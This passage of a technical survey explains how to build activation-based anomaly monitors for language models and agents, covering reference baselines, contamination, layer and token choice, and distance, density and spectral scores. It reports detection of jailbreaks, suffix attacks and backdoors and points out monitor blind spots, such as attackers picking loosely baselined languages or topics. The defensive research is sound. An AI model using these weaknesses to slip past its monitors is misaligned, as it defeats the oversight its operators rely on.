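When the team swapped in ordinary harmful prompts instead, detection of the suffix attack on Llama 3 stayed at 0.2%, so the jump to 100% came from the kind of prompt added. But detection of the other families fell on every model, and on Mistral it collapsed. A baseline has no malicious reference prompts to swap, so effects of this size may not carry over, but its scores still depend on which normal runs engineers choose.

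Even small flaws in the reference data measurably affected the results. Llama 2's reference set contained three badly formatted entries, and over 50 random draws, MTK's AUROC for the suffix attack rose with the number of such entries (a rank correlation of 0.83). The draws that MTK's developers had published were also unusually favourable, ranking first by average AUROC on three models and second on Llama 2.

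With false alarms limited to 1%, the probe caught an average of 41.6% of attacks on Llama 3, the highest rate of any internal detector, although average AUROC reached 0.962. At the same limit, the text check caught every suffix attack on three of the models, but averaged no more than 17% across all attack families. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection separately for each family, at a stated false-positive rate on realistic traffic, and repeating the test with several draws of the reference set. Their attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so the detection figures may be too high.

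### Conditions that may need their own baseline

Min and colleagues' result suggests that different tasks need different baselines, and language can matter too. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models refused harmless prompts more often in Indic languages than in English in all 20 comparisons. In every Indic language, cues that the model was being tested or observed also affected how often it refused harmless prompts, so runs collected during testing may be a poor baseline for deployment. Because outputs are computed from activations, these differences in refusal imply that the activations differ too.

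A normal run can be flagged simply because it is long. One of Kramár and colleagues' probe designs flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. That design uses the highest-scoring tokens, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. The probe they selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones. A baseline that scores an agent's run by its most deviant step can have the same problem, because a normal run of 40 steps is more likely to contain an odd step than a normal run of 5.

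In conversations, the topic may matter more than the number of turns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, activations stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing but drifted away during therapy-like and philosophical talks. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply. A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can also shift the position when it assigns a role, so rewriting the prompt may call for a new baseline.

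When a condition has a few distinct values and plenty of runs for each, engineers can group the runs by value and fit a separate baseline to each group, or stratum. For a numerical condition such as prompt length, they can use regression to adjust the baseline's mean and spread, as EEG researchers do for age. A rare language may have too few runs for either approach. Engineers can then estimate its mean from its own runs and use the spread from the larger groups, assuming the spread is similar.

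Regressing out a condition can also remove evidence of a fault. In *The Assistant Axis*, the further a model's first reply lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next turn (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). With a baseline adjusted for topic, the drift in therapy-like conversations would count as normal, even if it made harmful replies more likely. Adjusting for the length of the run can hide a fault in the same way, because a confused agent may take 40 steps over a 5-step job. Engineers should be wary of doing so and adjust instead for the length of the request, which is fixed beforehand. They should also expect attackers to choose whichever language or topic has the loosest baseline.

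### The dilemma of breadth

A narrow reference set makes harmless but unfamiliar inputs look anomalous. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a baseline with a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. The baseline scored each conversation by its Mahalanobis distance from safe ones in the guard model's last layer. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the combination flagged 98.4% of 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none of them.

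Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false alarm rate to 7.6%, while the share of unsafe conversations caught stayed at 44.8%, averaged over seven new kinds of failure and one familiar kind. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the flagged conversations are harmless. The result is encouraging, but 7.6% is still several times the target. The test also included only harmless Swahili conversations, so it could not show whether a failure in Swahili would still be flagged.

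Rewording can cause false alarms too. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on plainly worded harmless prompts, aiming for about 1% false alarms on a typical model. They then tested the monitors on harmless requests written in alarming words or in the style of a jailbreak. Latent Guard, which compares activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, flagged 30% of these requests, and a trained probe flagged 35%. Both monitors were built using labelled examples, so the problem is not limited to monitors that use baselines.

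A broad reference set can hide faults. Suppose an activation has a mean of 0 on one task and 4 on another, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A run of the first task that reaches 4 is four standard deviations above that task's mean. If engineers pool the two tasks in equal numbers, the mean becomes 2 and the standard deviation about 2.2, so the same run is only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. Separate baselines let the reference data cover both tasks without hiding the fault, provided the monitor can match each run to its task.

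Another approach is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes as the distance from a task's own runs minus the distance from a broad collection of text. The subtraction lowers the scores of runs that are unusual by any standard, so the runs that still score high are unusual mainly for the task. This should reduce false alarms from rare wording, but it could also hide a fault that produces activity that would be unusual in any context.

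### Contamination

A reference or calibration set is contaminated if it includes faulty runs that nobody noticed. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that this is common in practice and that operators rarely know the share of bad examples. Even a small share can make a strict threshold miss many faults. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration runs are faulty and score higher than all the others. A threshold set to flag the top 1% of the set flags only 10 of them, so the monitor will miss about half of all such faults while flagging almost no normal runs.

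Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) deliberately contaminated a reference pool in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. Their detector looks for customers trying to copy a model through its answers. It compares the text of each batch of 1,500 queries, not the model's activations, with past traffic. With a clean pool, it caught 59.7% of batches in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker. When attack queries made up 1% of the pool, it caught 31.0%. At 5%, it caught 0.3% and flagged 62.7% of clean batches, because the attacked batches now matched the pool's mixture and the clean ones did not. A monitor that scores single runs is less prone to this reversal, since most of its reference runs are still normal. Engineers can test how much contamination it tolerates by adding known failures to its reference set.

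The usual remedy is to remove suspicious runs before fitting. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* proposes training a network to reproduce each example and tracking how its accuracy on each one changes early in training. The method then removes every example whose pattern of change resembles few others. It needs no estimate of the share of bad examples, but it may also remove rare normal examples, which narrows the baseline. Alternatively, engineers can keep every run and estimate the spread with a robust method, which reduces the influence of outliers.

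Neither remedy helps if the whole reference set contains the fault. Min and colleagues tested models with backdoors, behaviours planted during training that a hidden trigger sets off. One version of Llama 3 gave backdoor-like answers even without the trigger, so its clean runs already contained the fault. The monitor missed 77% of the attacks on that version, compared with an average of 4.2% for the other 13. To prevent this, Min and colleagues would have needed normal runs from a model they already trusted, which their method is designed not to need.

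### Privacy and stored traffic

The most representative runs are often private conversations, and storing their activations instead of their text does not protect users' privacy. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and describes an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from them. It concludes that stored activations deserve the same legal protection as the prompts. The algorithm needs the model's weights, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes, but the company that operates the model has them.

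A company can remove personal details before computing activations, much as Kramár and colleagues used user traffic without personal data. Realistic invented names are probably better replacements than blanks, since live runs will contain names. The company can also delete the individual runs after fitting and keep only means and covariances. It then holds much less private material, but it cannot refit the baseline for a new model, because that requires the original text. It could keep a small set of conversations from paid testers or consenting customers to rerun through the new model.

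### A sampling plan for a customer-service agent

Suppose a retailer's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, and its operators can tolerate flagging 1% of normal runs. The numbers in this plan are invented.

| Stratum | Runs per month | Reference set | Calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, order tracking | 45,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| English, refunds | 25,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| English, account changes | 12,000 | 1,000 | 240 |
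| Spanish, order tracking | 9,000 | 1,000 | 180 |
| Spanish, refunds | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Spanish, account changes | 3,000 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Everything else | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,000 | 1,980 |

The reference set has the same number of runs from every stratum, so that the team can estimate the mean for Spanish account changes as accurately as the mean for English order tracking. The calibration set matches the traffic mix, because a single threshold will apply to all six strata and should flag 1% of actual traffic. The 60 calibration runs for Spanish account changes are too few to support a separate 1% threshold. If that stratum later produces most of the alarms, the team will need to collect more runs from it.

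"Everything else" covers other languages and unusual requests. The team doesn't score these runs but has people read a sample of them. If it scored them against the six baselines, most might look anomalous, and at 1% of traffic, they alone could use up the whole alarm budget.

A run qualifies as normal if the order database shows the correct result, the agent opened only that customer's records, and the customer did not return with the same problem within two weeks. Reviewers read a sample of the rejected runs to find harmless types, such as abandoned chats, that should be restored. The team takes at most one run per customer and draws the reference set from the first three weeks of the month and the calibration set from the fourth. It adjusts for the length of the customer's first message within each stratum. Before changing the system prompt, the team reruns a few hundred stored conversations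 with the new wording and checks whether their scores change.

Reviewers then read 300 randomly chosen runs that passed the checks. If they find no faults, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted runs are faulty. That bound is too loose for a 1% alarm budget, since even 20 faulty runs could fill all the places above the threshold. Reviewers therefore also read the 40 highest-scoring calibration runs, where a hidden fault would distort the threshold most. They remove a run only if they find a fault in it, because deleting normal runs for their high scores would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms later.

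## Recording activations and measuring distance from normal

After a team has chosen its normal runs, it must decide which activations to keep from each one and how to compute an anomaly score from them. These decisions depend on each other because some scores need the individual reference vectors, while others need only averages.

### Choosing layers

Different attacks can disturb a model at different depths. Min and colleagues compared three kinds and found that jailbreaks produced their largest anomalies in early layers, while instructions hidden in emails or code produced theirs in middle layers. Backdoors showed up in the later half of the network, at a depth that varied between models. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, but it is a reason to record more than one layer.

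Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a separate baseline at every layer of three older 12-layer language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They then tested whether the unacceptable sentence in a pair scored as more anomalous than the acceptable one. This worked best at layer 9 in BERT, layer 11 in RoBERTa and layer 6 in XLNet, and accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer of all three. In the lowest layers the score mostly reflected how rare the words were, so a monitor there would flag unusual vocabulary. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as a customer serving a waitress, did not score as clearly more anomalous at any layer, although the models' own word probabilities separated those pairs about as well as the others.

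The best layer is hard to predict for current models too. Naagarajan and Streif got their best results on agents from the final layer. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, tested a score on six small Qwen models with 24 layers each. Layer 20 worked best in five of them, but in every model the worst layer was within 0.08 AUROC of the best. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer by its results on harmful test prompts. This method uses labels, and the layer it picks may be wrong for a fault that nobody has seen.

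Recording every layer avoids having to choose among them, but layers without a signal can dilute the signal from the layer that has one. On one backdoored version of Qwen2.5-14B, the best single layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.989, but Min and colleagues' combined score missed 10% of the attacks.

Min and colleagues also record the change from one layer to the next instead of the residual stream itself:

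δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1)

The residual stream at layer 20 still includes what layer 5 added to it, so an early disturbance can raise the anomaly scores of many later layers. The differences between consecutive layers give a better idea of where the disturbance began.

### Choosing tokens

A 500-token prompt yields 500 vectors at each layer, but most scores need a single vector. The usual solution is to keep the vector at the last prompt token, which can summarise the whole prompt because of attention. Naagarajan and Streif add that every step of an agent's run has a last prompt token, just before the agent acts, so steps are always compared at the same point. An average over the whole step would mix in the text that the agent then wrote. A monitor that reads only the last prompt token can stop a response before it starts, but it can't detect a fault that begins halfway through the answer.

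Alternatively, engineers can combine all the tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares three options for monitors that detect a named subject in a text. The last token worked best for environmental content, while the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content. Averaging dilutes short signals. If 5 of 500 tokens shift by 10 standard deviations, the average shifts by only 0.1 standard deviations. The maximum keeps the signal but is sensitive to a single odd token.

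Kramár and colleagues tried a compromise for Gemini, using trained probes as monitors. They averaged the probe's scores over each short window of neighbouring tokens and took the highest average. One odd token affects a window's average less than it affects the plain maximum, while a faulty passage that fills the window keeps its full score. The same calculation would work for a baseline's token scores.

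### A few very large values

Some activations are so large that they can dominate a distance measurement. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report values of about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 coordinates per token. These values occur in a few coordinates of the first token, and sometimes in other tokens that carry little meaning. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that such values arise abruptly at one layer and persist through the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, the vector containing them was nearly the same regardless of the input.

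If one coordinate of an activation vector is 400 and the other 2,047 are about 1 in size, the vector's squared length is about 162,000, and the large coordinate accounts for 98.7% of it. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even if their other coordinates are unrelated. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes this effect in earlier models, where a few "rogue" dimensions dominated the similarity between any two tokens. Subtracting the mean helps only partly. If the large coordinate varies by 10%, or 40 units, it still adds as much to a squared distance as 1,600 coordinates that each vary by 1.

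Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation puts them on the same scale, but only if the team keeps tokens with extreme values out of the reference data. Suppose a coordinate is 400 on the first token of every 500-token page and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 elsewhere. Pooling all the tokens raises the standard deviation to about 18. A fault that pushes the coordinate to 10 on a later token then has a z-score of about 0.5 instead of 10.

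*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this by leaving out the marker at the start of each text. A baseline that reads only the last prompt token usually avoids it too. For other tokens, the finding of Mao and colleagues suggests checking a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward step. In each of the six models they examined, one such coordinate controls whether a token develops massive values. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it averaged about 8.8 on the affected tokens, and in their worked example every other coordinate stayed below 2.

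### Raw activations, features and attribution scores

Raw activations are the simplest to record, but their coordinates have no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to a recognisable subject, which helps people explain an alarm. Johnston and colleagues used a simple score, the number of active features that were never active in the reference set. This score depends on the size of the reference set, because a larger set leaves fewer features unseen.

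An SAE also loses some of the information in the activations, so a baseline built on its features can't detect a fault in the lost part. When Luo and colleagues replaced the activations of Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.198.

Attribution scores measure how much each part of the network matters for the answer. Johnston and colleagues asked how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if they replaced the output of an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, with its average. A gradient gives an approximate answer for all heads at once:

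effect ≈ (ā − a) · ∂y/∂a

Here a is the head's output, ā is its average, and y is the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". The method needs a backward pass through the network, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. It also needs a specific output to explain, and an open-ended answer has no obvious one.

Johnston and colleagues compared these options on models they had trained to answer by a faulty rule when certain names appeared in the prompt. Raw activations and SAE features worked well or poorly in the same settings, with a correlation of 0.99 between their AUROCs. The correlation was 0.60 for raw activations and attribution. Attribution was worse overall, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not. Simply joining the two kinds of data did not improve detection, so raw activations are a sensible default.

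### What it costs to store them

Each token in Llama 3.1 8B has 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB. The table applies this figure to the retailer's 100,000 monthly conversations, assuming 2,000 tokens each. Summary statistics take four bytes per number because they need more precision.

| What the team keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every token, all layers | 52 TB per month |
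| Every token, one layer | 1.6 TB per month |
| Last prompt token of one step per run, all layers | 26 GB per month |
| Mean and covariance of each layer | 2.1 GB in total |
| Mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, all layers | 1 MB in total |

The summaries stay the same size however many runs the team adds. It can update them as each vector x arrives and then discard the vector. With n the number of vectors so far, m their mean and S a running sum of products:

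m_new = m + (x − m) / n

S_new = S + (x − m)(x − m_new)ᵀ

The covariance is S / (n − 1). Each layer's covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries and takes up as much space as 8,192 raw vectors from that layer, so if the reference set has fewer than that, keeping the vectors takes less space. A single matrix for all 32 layers would also record how the layers vary with one another, but it would take up 69 GB. Llama 70B's vectors are twice as long, so each of its covariance matrices is four times as large.

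A team that needs individual vectors only during training can avoid storing them all. Luo and colleagues trained on a billion vectors from one layer. Storing these would have taken about 8 TB for Llama 3.1 8B. They instead computed the vectors in batches and held them in a fixed-size buffer, which they emptied after each use.

### Scoring each coordinate separately

The simplest score extends the clinical z-score to thousands of coordinates. Naagarajan and Streif's agent monitor uses the root mean square of the z-scores:

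s(x) = √[ (1/d) Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ]

Here d is the number of coordinates, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i in the reference set. An ordinary vector scores about 1, whatever the model's width. The calculation takes a few thousand operations per vector. A few dozen runs can give usable estimates because the method treats each coordinate separately.

The score is good at detecting small shifts in many coordinates. If every coordinate moves by half a standard deviation, the score rises from about 1 to about 1.12. But if a single coordinate out of 4,096 moves by 10 standard deviations, the score rises only to about 1.01, well within its normal variation. Flagging vectors by their largest z-score would catch that case but cause more false alarms. Even if all 4,096 coordinates were independent and bell-shaped, about 23% of normal vectors would have at least one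 coordinate more than four standard deviations from its mean.

A more serious weakness is that the score ignores how coordinates vary together, so it can miss a state with an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In normal runs they usually rise and fall together. The state (1.5, 1.5) fits this pattern, but (1.5, −1.5) doesn't. Both have a root-mean-square z-score of 1.5, so that score doesn't distinguish them.

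The Mahalanobis distance can:

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which normal runs vary little. In the example:

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

For (1.5, −1.5), the squared distance is (2.25 + 2.25 + 4.05) / 0.19 = 45, so the distance is about 6.7. For (1.5, 1.5), the squared distance is (2.25 + 2.25 − 4.05) / 0.19 = 2.37, so the distance is about 1.5.

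The difference between the two units explains the gap. In normal runs, this difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. In the state (1.5, −1.5), the difference is 3, which is 6.7 standard deviations from its mean of zero.

Unlike the coordinate-by-coordinate score, the Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the choice of axes. The state (0, 3), which stopped standing out when the axes turned by 45 degrees, has a distance of 3 at any angle.

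The distance assumes that normal activations form one roughly elliptical cloud. Li and colleagues show how it relates to a Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve:

D² = −2 log p(x) − d log(2π) − log |Σ|

Here p(x) is the probability density of x, and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The last two terms are the same for every x, so ranking vectors by Mahalanobis distance also ranks them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian. Scoring one vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 17 million multiplications. Scoring one at each of the 32 layers takes about 540 million, or about 7% of the multiplications Llama 3.1 8B needs to process a token. The added computation is noticeable when scoring every token but negligible when scoring only the last prompt token.

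### More coordinates than runs

Estimating the covariance matrix takes far more data than estimating the separate standard deviations. A matrix estimated from 200 vectors has nonzero variance in at most 199 directions. In a 4,096-dimensional space, that leaves at least 3,897 directions with zero variance, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula can't be computed.

Estimates remain poor even when vectors outnumber coordinates. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, set out the relevant result from random matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances that an engineer estimates from N vectors will spread over the range

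(1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))²

If the true variance is 1 in every direction, variances estimated from 16,384 vectors with 4,096 coordinates range from 0.25 to 2.25. A deviation along the direction with the lowest estimate would look twice as large as it is. Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 sentences (roughly 15,000 token vectors) for models with 768 coordinates. The same ratio of vectors to coordinates would require about 80,000 vectors for 4,096 coordinates.

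Shrinkage lets a team work with fewer. It mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix that has the same variance v in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ) Σ + λ v I

Here I is the identity matrix, v is the average estimated variance, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes a suitable λ from the data. The adjustment gives every direction some variance, but it also weakens real correlations. With λ = 0.2, the correlation in the two-unit example drops from 0.9 to 0.72, and the distance of (1.5, −1.5) falls from 6.7 to 4.0, so the point still stands out, but less clearly.

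Projection instead keeps only the directions in which normal runs vary most, known as the leading principal components. In the example, the leading component is the sum of the two units. The abnormal state, (1.5, −1.5), already had unremarkable z-scores, and its sum is zero, so it would look perfectly normal after projection. Min and colleagues report that the most telling anomalies in their tests appeared in low-variance directions, which projection discards.

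Their own solution is to reduce the dimensions in stages. They first compute a coordinate-by-coordinate distance at each layer, which turns 32 long vectors into 32 numbers. They then apply a Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage to those numbers, and 200 runs are enough for this step. The drawback is that this method ignores correlations between coordinates within a layer.

### States that are too close to the centre

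An activation vector can be unusual because it is too close to the mean, as well as too far from it. With 4,096 independent coordinates, nearly all normal vectors have a root-mean-square z-score between 0.97 and 1.03. A vector exactly at the mean would be very unusual, but it scores 0, so a detector that flags only high scores would treat it as normal. Real activations are correlated and vary more than this, but such a detector would still miss vectors that are unusually close to the mean.

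Llorente-Saguer uses a score that can flag deviations on both sides. It takes the leading principal component c of 200 harmless prompts and measures the angle between c and a new activation vector:

θ(x) = arccos( x · c / ‖x‖ )

The method then fits a bell curve to the angles of the harmless prompts and scores a new prompt by how improbable its angle is, whether too wide or too narrow. Scoring took less than half a millisecond on a laptop. Because the method reduces thousands of coordinates to one angle, it misses any fault that leaves the angle unchanged.

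Harmful prompts lay on opposite sides of normal in two model families. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the average angle was about 1.80 radians for harmful prompts and 1.17 for normal ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was about 1.34 for harmful prompts and 1.82 for normal ones. Llorente-Saguer reads this as a difference between the models, but it may be an artefact, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Software could return −c instead of c, which would turn every angle θ into π − θ. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, that would give 1.80 for harmful prompts and 1.32 for normal ones, close to the Qwen3.5-0.8B averages. The two-sided score is the same with either sign.

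The angles of the harmful prompts also varied about a tenth as much as those of normal prompts, so anomalous activity can be tightly clustered rather than scattered. This result doesn't show that harmfulness itself caused the clustering, because the harmful prompts all came from AdvBench, a collection of mostly short commands in a similar style. That similarity alone could produce a tight cluster.

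### How natural activations differ from synthetic ones

Researchers can test what a mean and covariance leave out by creating artificial activations that share them. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, did this with models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They recorded natural activations from ordinary documents and made three kinds of imitation:

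- Norm-matched vectors point in random directions but have realistic lengths.
- Shuffled vectors take each coordinate from a different natural vector, so every value is realistic but the correlations are gone, as in the state (1.5, −1.5).
- Gaussian vectors are random draws from a bell curve with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones.

The researchers inserted each vector into the model, ran it through the following layers and compared its length before and after:

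growth(x) = ‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖

Natural vectors generally grew moderately, while synthetic vectors shrank at many layers. At the best layer of each model, growth alone separated natural vectors from Gaussian ones with an AUROC of 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. Because the two sets have the same average squared Mahalanobis distance by construction, this separation shows that natural activations have structure that their mean and covariance don't capture.

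Finlayson and colleagues mapped this structure by rotating each natural vector step by step towards another direction and measuring how the layers' output changed. Close to a natural vector, small rotations changed the output relatively little. They call such a region a basin because the layers draw nearby states together. Between two natural vectors there was usually a barrier, where a small rotation changed the output a lot. Most pairs of synthetic vectors shared one basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins.

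Synthetic vectors also behaved more like natural ones as they passed through more layers, which the researchers interpret as error correction. If someone tampers with a model's activations directly, a monitor several layers later may therefore detect less of the disturbance than one immediately after it.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) zeroed random activations or added noise while a model read one of two sentences, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All eight models reached at least about 80% accuracy once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

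These experiments concern artificial disturbances. A jailbroken model or a confused agent computes its activations from real text in the usual way, so they count as natural here and may show normal growth. Adding growth to a baseline would take little computation, since it needs only two vector lengths per layer, but Finlayson and colleagues did not test it on real faults.

### Nearest neighbours and local outlier factor

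If normal activations fall into separate clusters, distance from a single mean can be a poor measure of abnormality. Suppose half the normal values of a coordinate lie near −5 and half near 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0, so a state at 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score even though normal runs almost never come near it.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by using the distance from a new vector to its k-th closest reference vector, with k often between 5 and 50. In the example, the state at 0 is about 5 units from most of its neighbours, so it stands out. But if one cluster is looser than another, a single threshold will flag too many normal states from the looser one.

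The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a vector with the density around its neighbours:

reach(x, y) = the larger of ‖x − y‖ and y's distance to its own k-th neighbour

density(x) = 1 / average reach(x, y) over x's k nearest neighbours

LOF(x) = average density of x's neighbours / density(x)

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 is normal. If a vector lies 2 units from its neighbours while they lie 0.5 units from theirs, its LOF is about 4.

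Both scores depend on distance being meaningful, so very large coordinates need rescaling first. Distance also becomes less informative in high dimensions. With 4,096 independent coordinates of equal spread, nearly all pairs of normal vectors are equally far apart, to within about 3%, so being the nearest neighbour means little. The effect is weaker in real activations because their coordinates are correlated. MTK, described by Tehabsim and colleagues, avoids raw distances by using only the order in which harmless and malicious reference prompts appear among a prompt's nearest neighbours.

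Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, these scores require storing every reference vector. Ten thousand vectors from one layer take up 82 MB, and comparing a new vector with all of them takes about 41 million multiplications. A few faulty runs contaminating the reference set barely move its mean, but if k of them are similar, the next run like them will have close neighbours and get a normal score.

Johnston and colleagues found that LOF did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance on average, but the two succeeded in the same settings, with a correlation of 0.97. Li and colleagues got no significant improvement from replacing a single Gaussian with a mixture of several. Neither result suggests that it helps much in practice to model the clusters that Finlayson and colleagues found, though the clusters are real. Separate baselines for separate tasks may already capture the clusters that matter.

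### Density models: tested and proposed

A density model estimates which activations are common without requiring them to form a single ellipse. Researchers have tested one flexible kind, the normalising flow, for flagging anomalous language-model activations without labelled faults. They have only proposed the same use for the large diffusion model of activations that Luo and colleagues published in 2026.

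A normalising flow is a network that transforms activations step by step into a simple distribution. Every step is reversible, so the density follows exactly:

log p(x) = log p₀(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

Here g is the flow, p₀ is the simple distribution, and the last term accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x. The anomaly score is −log p(x).

Johnston and colleagues tested a flow on Llama 3.1 8B, and its density reached an average AUROC of only 0.581. When they used a Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output instead, the average rose to 0.737. The same distance on the raw activations scored 0.741, so training the flow brought no improvement. The gap between density and distance was largest on addition problems, where the density scored 0.475 and the distance on the flow's output scored 0.994. The flow's output evidently kept information that the density did not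 capture. However, the researchers trained the flow on the original model, not on the altered copies they tested.

The poor result fits a known problem. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, notes that flows can assign a higher density to unfamiliar data than to their training data, and that even a perfect density model does not guarantee good detection. Detection can fail because the density can be highest where normal vectors almost never fall. In a Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates, for example, the density at the mean is about e²⁰⁴⁸ times as high as at a typical normal vector.

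*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) uses another kind of density model, a probabilistic circuit, to detect false statements. The method compresses the final-layer vector of the last token and flags vectors in low-density regions. But it trains on paired factual and hallucinated examples, so it is closer to a probe than to a baseline.

Diffusion models learn by removing noise. Luo and colleagues mix an activation x with random noise ε:

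z = (1 − t) x + t ε

Here t, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. A network u takes z and t as input and predicts ε − x, the direction from the activation to the noise. To do this well, it has to learn what real activations look like. The researchers trained such networks on a billion activations each, from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The largest network for the smaller model had 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the model itself. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

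Luo and colleagues compared generated activations with real ones by Fréchet distance, where lower is better. For the smaller Llama, the largest network scored 0.53, against 1.99 for an SAE's reconstructions and 0.22 between two sets of real activations. This test is fairly weak because the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so the Gaussian imitations of Finlayson and colleagues would do well on it. In a more convincing test, the researchers replaced real activations in Llama 3.1 8B with versions that the diffusion model had noised and cleaned up. Llama's prediction loss rose by only 0.051, about a quarter of the rise with the SAE.

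Luo and colleagues suggest that a high prediction error might flag unusual activations, but they list this as future work. The score would be the average error over several noise levels and draws:

s(x) = average of ‖u(z, t) − (ε − x)‖²

Chen, Moradi and Paynabar (2026) tested a closely related score in *Flow Mismatching*, using photographs of manufactured objects and a network trained only on normal images. The score was competitive with established methods, but this is little evidence that it would work on activations.

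The network for Llama 3.1 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, so 20 noise draws per token would take more than eight times as much computation as running Llama itself. A team could reserve this method for runs already ranked as unusual by a score that needs less computation. The team would probably also need to train the network on its own normal runs. Luo and colleagues trained theirs on general web text, so a customer-service agent that starts writing a recipe would look normal.

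### Spectral measures over a sliding window

All the scores so far judge one vector at a time. Spectral measures describe how a group of vectors spreads out. Ettori and colleagues collect the vectors of the last N tokens in a matrix H, with one row per token, and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The squares of these values, divided by N, are the eigenvalues λᵢ, which measure how much activity lies along each main direction in the window. The researchers then track summaries such as the ratio λ₁/λ₂ and the spectral entropy:

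S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

Entropy is low when a few directions dominate. For example, shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give 0.39, while three equal shares give 1.10. Another summary measures how far the eigenvalues depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes pure noise. Ettori and colleagues expect a hallucinating model to drift towards this pattern because its activations lose structure. Their measurements only partly support this. The hallucinated answers were closer to noise and had higher entropy, but they also had larger leading eigenvalues, which usually indicate structure.

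With N tokens and D numbers per token, the number of operations grows as N² × D. For 50 tokens and all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, this is about 330 million operations per window, a small fraction of the computation needed to generate 50 tokens. A shorter window detects changes sooner but gives noisier estimates.

Rotating every vector in a window in the same way would not change the eigenvalues, so a model could move from one kind of content to an equally structured but harmful kind without changing the score. Ettori and colleagues also compute the eigenvalues without subtracting the mean, so the largest one partly reflects the average activation and would jump if a token with massive values entered the window.

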